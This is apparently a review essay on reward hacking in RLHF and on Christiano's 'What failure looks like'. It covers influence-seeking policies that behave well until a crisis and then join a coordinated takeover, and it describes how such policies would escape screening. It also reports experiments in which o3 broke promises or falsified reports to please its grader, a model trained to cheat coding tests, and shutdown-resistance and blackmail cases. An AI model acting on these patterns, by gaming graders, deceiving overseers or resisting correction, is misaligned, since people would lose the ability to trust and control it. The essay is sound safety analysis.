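RLHF mostly uses a gentler constraint, the penalty β ln(π/ρ) in Ziegler and colleagues' formula R = r − β ln(π/ρ). It is usually called the KL penalty because its average is β times the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the original model ρ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the penalty becomes large when the policy often gives outputs that the original model would rarely have given.

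In a simple example, the original model gives an honest answer 99.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 3. A policy that gives each answer half the time earns an average reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the original model is 2.76. With β at 1, subtracting the KL penalty leaves −0.76, which is worse than not training at all. The best policy at that setting gives the exploit 0.7% of the time. That share rises to 44% with β at 0.3 and to practically 100% with β at 0.1.

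The penalty kept text coherent, as Ziegler and colleagues had expected. Without it, a policy trained to write cheerful text produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In some runs they adjusted β, the penalty's weight, automatically by up to 2% at a time to hold the divergence near a target.

The penalty's record as a defence against reward hacking is more mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it did no more for true quality than stopping training early, though in the experiments of Wang and colleagues it may have prevented an outright decline. It can't do more partly because it ignores whether a change is good. If the rare answer in the example above were a brilliant solution instead of an exploit, the penalty would suppress it just as strongly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the formal point that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not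 in which direction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that the original model also has to be fairly good, because staying close to a poor model limits performance, and loosening the penalty allows the exploitation to return.

The penalty can even lower accuracy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a checking program accepted some bad answers along with good ones, and training was already making the bad ones rarer. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the policy back toward its original mix of good and bad answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

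A quantilizer restricts rare outputs more tightly than the KL penalty does. The penalty limits only an average, so the policy in the heavy-tailed example could make certain outputs ten million times likelier while barely increasing the penalty. A 0.1-quantilizer would have made them at most ten times likelier.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested whether distance from the original model is harmful in itself. Without a penalty for distance, policies trained with an ordinary reward model moved far away and performed badly. When the reward model was trained further to be pessimistic, so that it would not overrate unfamiliar answers, policies still moved far away but performed well. This supports Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 explanation that the danger comes from the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text. It also suggests that developers could do without the penalty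 if they had a reward model they could trust on such text. They generally don't have one, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as a typical part of RLHF.

### Helping the evaluator

Recursive reward modeling, the most ambitious proposal in the 2018 agenda, was meant to improve the human judgements, whereas the remedies above do not correct evaluators' mistakes.

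Recursive reward modelling trains AI systems in stages. People first train an assistant on a task simple enough for them to judge alone. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, which lets them train a more capable system, and that system helps with the next task. Leike and colleagues gave the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and others report on the characters or the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs themselves, so they could judge whether an assistant had done it well.

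They supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, which Irving and colleagues had introduced in their work on debate. Finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start can take an enormous amount of time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. Ordinary reward modeling suits problems of this form, where the system finds an answer and the person checks it. An assistant extends this to answers the person can't check alone. A good plan, for example, must survive every objection. A person can't consider every objection, but an assistant can search for the most damaging one, and then the person has to judge only that.

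The plan depends on two conditions that might not hold. First, the assistants' tasks must cover everything that matters, since the next system may sacrifice whatever they leave out. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the judging and another look for gaps. Second, errors must not accumulate across stages, and the researchers left open whether they would. If errors grow by 20% at each stage, they are about six times as large after ten stages, but if they shrink by 20% at each stage, only about a tenth remains.

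There was little evidence either way in 2018. The closest was a debate experiment in which two agents argued over an image before a classifier that could see only a few of its pixels. The debate made the classifier more accurate. Leike and colleagues asked whether people could still judge such a debate if the agents were more persuasive than the people judging them. A later experiment by Wen and colleagues is relevant here, because the arguments a model gave for its answers misled evaluators instead of helping them. But the model that wrote those arguments was the same one rewarded for gaining approval. Recursive reward modeling uses separate assistants that are rewarded for useful help with the evaluation, so the experiment shows a risk with one kind of help but doesn't test the proposal itself.

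Assistance also matters for the remedies that rely on correction, because online feedback and adversarial training remove only the loopholes that evaluators recognise. Suppose a reward model has 100 loopholes and evaluators would recognise 90 of them. Enough rounds of correction will remove those 90, and any further exploitation must use the other ten. The evaluators then see no reward hacking, and the developers may conclude that the problem is solved. According to this objection, correction leaves fewer failures, but the ones that remain are harder to detect. The copied summaries fit this objection fairly well, since regular feedback never discouraged copying, a shortcut that the evaluators approved of.

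The reply is that evaluators can be helped to recognise more loopholes. When OpenAI added white lines to the robot's scene, evaluators could easily see a trick that had been invisible to them, and ordinary feedback could then correct it. Good assistants might do the same for other work, so that evaluators recognise 98 loopholes instead of 90. This answers the objection only if the assistants notice loopholes the evaluators miss. Assistants that learned from the same people may have the same blind spots, much as reward models built on the same pretrained network share mistakes.

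An experiment could measure how far the reply holds. Researchers would choose tasks where they know the right answers and the evaluators do not, run several rounds of correction with and without assistants, and count the faults that evaluators catch and miss. If missed faults fell about as fast as caught ones even without assistants, the objection would lose most of its force. If missed faults fell only with assistants, both the objection and the reply would be right.

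## Easily measured goals and influence-seeking in "What failure looks like"

The warnings about reward models and evaluators mostly concern a single policy and the reward that trains it. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano asked what could happen once such systems ran much of the economy and the state. He thought failure would probably not look like a powerful, malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. Part I describes a slow decline in which machine learning serves whatever people can measure and human intentions lose influence over events. Part II describes policies that seek influence, behave well while this helps them, and stop behaving well in a crisis. Christiano presented the two as parts of one story, but they rest on different premises, and someone could accept either without the other.

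### Part I: goals that people can measure quickly

Trial and error works well when results come back quickly. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model Bob's behaviour and search for a message that will persuade him. To help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, the campaign has to understand the question, because it can't quickly find out whether its help was any good. If a message takes a day to test and a decision takes five years to judge, ten years allow about 3,650 rounds of improvement for persuasion and two for advice. More computers allow more tests in each round but don't shorten the five-year wait.

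In Christiano's other examples, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and making people feel less uncertain is easier to measure than increasing what they know. He argued that machine learning will widen the gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can, and that it will strengthen institutions' existing preference for measurable goals.

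Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month and residents report 600 of them. One policing strategy prevents 100 crimes, which leaves 900 crimes and about 540 reports. Another prevents none but makes reporting so tedious that residents report only 450. A department that tries both and keeps the one with fewer reports will choose the second.

Christiano expected people to cope with such problems for a while by noticing failures, improving the proxy and restricting the worst behaviour. The city, for example, might survey victims. But as the systems grew more complex, repairing proxies would become too hard for human reasoning alone, and people would start to find repairs by trial and error as well. They would then need a quick measure of whether a repair had worked, such as a fall in complaints about the crime figures, and that measure would be another proxy. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing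 simple goals would work against any large-scale repair.

The argument depends mostly on this last step. The earlier steps describe an ordinary Goodhart problem, which online feedback or a better measure might correct. Christiano's more distinctive claim is that correction will eventually fail because it will come to depend on the process it is meant to correct.

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes a real case close to the police example. CompStat, a management system in American police departments, tied officers' promotion and pay to crime figures. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that crime had really fallen by about 40%. If both figures are right, the share of crimes that were recorded had fallen by two-thirds. Crime still fell considerably, although other successful programmes began at the same time. Clarke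 thought it plausible that the pressure to improve the figures left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been.

The CompStat case, which involved no machine learning, supports the early premises but counts slightly against the last one, since people did find out. Clarke argued that machine learning systems may be harder to catch because they are harder to interpret than human institutions. In the comments on Clarke's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that such systems are more interpretable than the people they would replace. Another commenter found it easier to understand why an editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Clarke agreed that Shah had a point if AI systems replace individual workers, but thought that an institution designed around AI from the start could still be hard to understand.

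### What would count against Part I

Christiano wrote that there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a while, and looking prosperous is one of the goals the systems pursue. A rich and contented society is therefore compatible with Part I, as is one that successfully repairs its proxies, since he expected repairs to work at first and did not say when they would stop working. This makes Part I close to impossible to refute as a forecast of how things end.

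The premises of Part I are easier to test. If machine learning favours goals that people can measure quickly, organisations that adopt it should improve faster on quick measures than on slow ones that nobody uses as a target. A researcher could compare police reports with victim surveys, or test scores with what pupils remember five years later, before and after organisations adopt AI. If both kinds of measure improved at similar rates across many organisations, the premise would lose much of its support. The researcher would have to choose the slow measure in advance, because otherwise a defender of Part I could say that it had become a target too.

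The claim about repair can also be partly tested by measuring the time between a proxy's failure and its correction. Part I implies that this time will eventually lengthen as systems become more complex. One commenter expected the opposite, because people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. The evidence would favour the commenter if repairs became steadily faster and were confirmed by people who did not depend on the systems involved.

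Even a society with badly broken proxies might recover later. Clarke pointed out that Part I involves no extinction, so it would be a permanent catastrophe only if people couldn't turn back, and suggested five reasons why they might not:

- Short-term incentives. Anyone who gives up the AI falls behind those who keep it. In nineteenth-century New Zealand, Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed.
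- Regulatory capture. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions, as oil companies have done over climate law.
- Genuine ambiguity. The measured results look good, and critics have only a vague sense that something is missing.
- Dependency. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Early farming communities could not easily return to foraging once their populations had grown.
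- Opposition. The systems themselves resist being switched off, because that would lower their scores.

Clarke called these precedents far from decisive. Shah thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect permanence. It also remained unclear how bad the result would be. The possibilities Clarke described ranged from humanity's slow extinction to a world that is better than today's but still wastes most of its potential.

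### Part II: influence-seeking without an error in the reward

Part II starts from the fact that training tries out many policies and refines those that score well. Christiano expected that some of these policies would eventually understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach particular goals. A policy that pursues influence will score well on almost any training objective, because developers deploy the systems that perform well and discard the rest. A policy that pursues the intended goal will also score well, so developers can't use the score to distinguish the two.

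In a hypothetical set of 1,000 policies, 900 are clumsy, 90 competently pursue the intended goal and 10 competently seek influence. Training keeps the 100 that score highest, which removes all the clumsy ones and raises the share of influence-seekers from 1% to 10%. The ratio of influence-seekers to policies that pursue the intended goal is still one to nine, and further selection on the same score will not change it.

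Influence-seeking can cause harm even if the reward contains no mistakes and the model gap, the judgement gap and the computation gap are all zero. The influence-seeking policy earns a high score in training for behaviour that really is good. It does harm later, when it is in a situation where behaving badly would gain it more. In a Goodhart argument about a proxy, some behaviour scores higher than it deserves, and a more accurate proxy would help. Here even perfectly accurate scores would not help, because they measure how the policy behaved in training but not why. Goodhart's law covers this case only if good behaviour in training counts as a proxy for good behaviour at all times, which is how Garrabrant classified the treacherous turn.

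A commenter raised the boat-racing agent as a counterexample. If good performance is the best route to influence, the boat should have finished the race to earn its developers' trust, but it circled in the lagoon instead. Christiano answered that he worried more about influence-seeking appearing inside a system by chance and then spreading through selection within it than about a system that is given a goal and works out that influence would help. The boat is also a poor test because it had no understanding of its developers, and the argument applies only to policies that understand the world well.

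Screening out influence-seekers is difficult because if people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. Christiano compared attempts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system and argued that they work only while the people or programs doing the checking have information the influence-seeker lacks. Once AI systems outthink people, other AI systems have to do the checking, and training may have made those systems seek influence too.

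While people can still recover from a failure, an influence-seeking system does best by being useful and looking harmless. Its incentives change once people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. Christiano expected such a failure to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems start to fail, conditions become more unusual, and more systems fail as a result. He also described a version without violence, in which leaders find one day that nobody carries out their orders.

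### How confident Christiano was

Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers rather than policies that pursue the intended goal. He thought it "very plausible" that influence-seekers would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

He feared influence-seeking because a wide variety of goals lead to it, while the intended goal is a narrow target. A comment under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* disputes counting arguments like this one unless they also consider which goals a neural network tends to learn. If 1,000 goals would lead to influence-seeking but training has only a 0.01% chance of producing each one, their combined chance is 10%, and the single intended goal could still have a 50% chance.

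He found it reassuring that training changes a policy gradually. A policy may learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to benefit from influence-seeking, and later training would then build on that. But he thought this protection might not last. If a more sophisticated policy still represents the goal imperfectly, making it slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score just as much as improving that representation.

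In the comments on the 2019 post, Christiano said he expected, as his median outcome, that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he put the chance of the outcomes he was describing at "tens of percent" and said that if the problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably come first. He was less committal about warnings in the 2019 post, where he suggested that if people handled small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one before the disaster.

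### Replies about the story

Several commenters objected to how Christiano told the story. One worried that a single vivid scenario would stick in readers' minds and crowd out others, such as AI-driven propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, or groups of people settling space and building terrible utopias. Christiano replied that he was describing only what happens if people fail at intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He regarded most of the other scenarios as separate problems.

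Another commenter thought the wording hid the role of force. An article in Vox had taken "influence" to mean social influence, which made the danger seem to be machines that are very good at persuasion. Christiano agreed that this was a mistake. He considered control of the military a central example of influence, and he accepted that there had been a miscommunication about how the story ends. He was still reluctant to emphasise robot armies, because he expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity in war. He also conceded that Part I was misleading in one respect. It described the last period in which people could have changed the outcome, and a machine takeover might follow perhaps a year later.

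A more substantial objection to the collapse in Part II was that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other. The commenter who raised it compared them to world leaders, who could all launch coups on the same day but are unlikely to unless they can coordinate. Another commenter answered that such failures don't require much coordination, and pointed to the many military commanders who made themselves warlords in early twentieth-century China.

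Christiano later described the situation as having two stable outcomes, like a revolt. Each system does better by obeying if it expects the others to obey, and by joining a takeover if it expects them to join. Suppose joining a successful takeover gains a system 1 point and joining a failed one loses it 9. It will join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 90%. A system that would lose 99 points needs to be more than 99% sure. The objection is therefore a reason to expect a higher threshold, but not to expect that there is none. The example also shows why a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of future behaviour, since every system behaves well until it reaches the threshold, and similar systems may reach it at about the same time.

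The writer of a late, harsher comment had returned to the post for examples of influence-seeking agents and found it "very vague". The post doesn't specify what the failing systems would do, whether they would need control of armies, or how closely they would have to cooperate, and this made the commenter less confident in the scenario. The complaint is fair, but it applies more to the post's account of the collapse than to its claim about training scores, which is quite precise.

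### Narrow systems and long plans

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, read Part I as a warning about narrow systems trained on easy metrics, and doubted that such systems could do what Christiano described. A company's AI that practised extortion would have to avoid arrest months later. A police AI that hid its failures would have to deal with surveys, journalists and academic studies. Both take general reasoning over long periods, and a system capable of that might also be able to learn a vaguer and better goal. Ngo also thought the pressure to hand over power was weak. Large technology companies have huge cash reserves, governments regulate finance and medicine to prevent much smaller harms, and millions of systems with different simple goals might mostly cancel each other out.

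Christiano answered that he had never meant to restrict Part I to narrow systems. The systems in both parts understand the world in detail. The trial and error is done by people, who choose systems by their results without understanding how the systems work. He also said he was not assuming that competition would increase. Measurable goals would become easier to pursue than other goals, so whoever pursued them would gain a larger share of resources.

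This moved the disagreement to how a policy would behave in situations unlike its training. Developers can't wait ten years for each training example, so they train on short tasks and hope the policy will generalize to long ones. Ngo expected a policy trained on many instructions to learn to follow instructions, because its input includes the instructions it responds to but not the reward. Christiano thought it could just as naturally learn to do whatever the person would rate highly. A policy that learned either one would behave the same way as long as it couldn't fool its evaluators.

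Ngo hoped that a second kind of measurement would reveal the difference. Developers need quick feedback for training, but they can spend years studying a system after release, and a policy that never trained on those studies would not have learned to game them. Christiano doubted that this was enough. He described developers who train on judgements made after a week, use judgements made after a year to decide which policies to keep, and care about judgements made after a century. A policy could do well after a year and still fail later, especially if developers keep replacing the ones that fail the one-year check. By the end, Ngo was considerably more sympathetic to the argument and no longer fully endorsed the original criticism. Both agreed that the main question was how motivations carry over to new situations, and neither had an experiment that could settle it.

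### Whether trained models pursue reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

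Simply telling the model what the grader wants would not work well, because a capable model may recognise a test and act accordingly. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through further training:

1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, describing what the grader rewards. A matching set gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference.
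2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The opposing preferences matter because, in early trials with only one preference, a model that learned what one authority wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too, so its behaviour did not show which authority it was trying to please. The documents also never described an AI acting on the preferences, so the model had no examples to imitate.

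In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and it could finish the work only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it did:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version mostly sided with the grader. The gap widened in the same way in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators. It also widened on average for harmless choices of coding style, though the increase was small or uncertain in some settings. When the conflict was between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed relatively little over training.

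Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a user, a grader or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four settings, which they attributed to weak training. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its coding style shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

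In this setting the late version of o3 behaved more as Christiano had feared than as Ngo had hoped. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is better evidence that a model can act on beliefs about reward than transcripts of cheating are, because a mere habit of cheating would not reverse when those beliefs changed. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks with an automated grader, whereas Ngo and Christiano were discussing human ratings. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the rate in either one.

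### From reward to influence

A policy that follows the grader may pursue reward for its own sake, or it may pursue reward to avoid modification and gain influence later. Of these two motives, Part II describes only the second, and Højmark and colleagues state that their measure can't separate them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the broader point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in use, depending on the motive.

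Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, considers how the motives might come apart. It proposes an honest test, in which developers give a model real control over its own training in an isolated container and see what it does. The idealised cases look like this:

| What the policy pursues | Training score | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' intended goal | High | Behaves well |
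| Reward in the current episode | High | Sets its reward to the maximum, if it trusts the offer |
| Influence over the AI's behaviour once in use | High | Behaves well, to avoid removal |
| A long-term goal that needs power | High | Behaves well, to avoid removal |

An honest test can therefore expose reward-seekers but not influence-seekers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 policies seek reward, 90 pursue the intended goal and 10 seek influence, and that the test removes 95% of the reward-seekers. Policies with the intended goal rise from 9% to 62% of those left, and influence-seekers rise from 1% to 7%. Redwood Research worries more about developers who train a model against the test, because a reward-seeker might then learn to distrust the offer or turn into an influence-seeker. Christiano described a similar risk, in which a system that gets a low reward for a small piece of mischief may learn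 to avoid either all mischief or only the kind that people will catch.

The essay also gives a reason to expect fewer of the long-term planners in the last row. Such a policy has to retain the information that it behaves well only to serve its distant goal. Training never uses the part of its reasoning that would tell it when to stop behaving well, so that part may degrade and leave a policy that simply pursues reward or influence. This weakens the case for the most dramatic form of Part II, but a policy that pursues influence for its own sake would still be a concern.

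Direct searches for power-seeking have found little of it. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put leading language models in charge of a simulated computer system and looked for attempts to gain resources or autonomy, preserve themselves, alter their environment or hide what they were doing. After correcting for errors in the automated judging, they estimated rates between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. Their method detected power-seeking every time they told models to seek power, so it is unlikely that the rates were low because the method missed cases. The models showed more gaming of the task and more resistance to having their goals changed.

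This is good evidence that today's models don't commonly grab power when they have the chance. It's weaker evidence against Part II. Christiano expected influence-seekers to look harmless until a crisis, so he too would have predicted a low rate. The resistance to changed goals is arguably closer to his concern, because an influence-seeking policy has a reason to prevent its own replacement. But a model that merely keeps following its first instructions would show the same resistance.

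Experiments in which models resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail are similarly ambiguous. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that such behaviour can be a side effect of competently pursuing an ordinary task, since a system can't finish its work once it is switched off. It adds that none of the three research groups behind the experiments believes that current models care about their own survival, and that Anthropic has not seen the blackmail outside its tests. The behaviour could still matter if models became more capable, whatever its cause. But a single assigned task can be enough to produce something that looks like influence-seeking, so it is hard to count these cases as evidence of the kind of influence-seeking that Christiano thought selection would produce.

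### From one model to a society

Experiments on single models can test the early premises of both arguments, such as whether training makes a model attend to what its grader will check, or whether a model behaves differently when it believes that nobody can correct it. They can't show that an economy would come to depend on such models, that repairs would fail, or that many systems would turn against people at the same time. Those claims depend on how companies and governments respond, which laboratory experiments hold fixed.

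Part I has some support at an intermediate scale, within AI research. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system trying to do well on whatever people check. It argues that developers can check capabilities work fairly easily, by running experiments and seeing whether scores improve, while safety and strategy work is much harder to check. AI could then speed up capabilities work while producing safety and strategy work that only looks convincing. The essay also offers another explanation, that models are worse at tasks for which they received little feedback. Either explanation would fit Christiano's first premise, but the remedies differ. Better instructions might redirect a model that is trying to please its checkers, but they would not supply a skill it never learned.

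The most useful evidence on Part II would show whether systems act together. Redwood Research expects a model that cares only about reward in its current episode to report another copy's misbehaviour if reporting earns reward, because it gains nothing from the other copy's success. Developers could use such models to monitor each other, at least until the misbehaviour became too subtle for people to confirm. A model that seeks influence has more reason to stay quiet, since exposing its copy might lead developers to withdraw them both. Researchers could give models chances to report copies of themselves, vary whether a report would lead to the model's own withdrawal, and repeat the test with models from several developers. If models did not recognise the test and reported their copies just as readily when they would be withdrawn too, the simultaneous failure in Part II would look considerably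 less likely.
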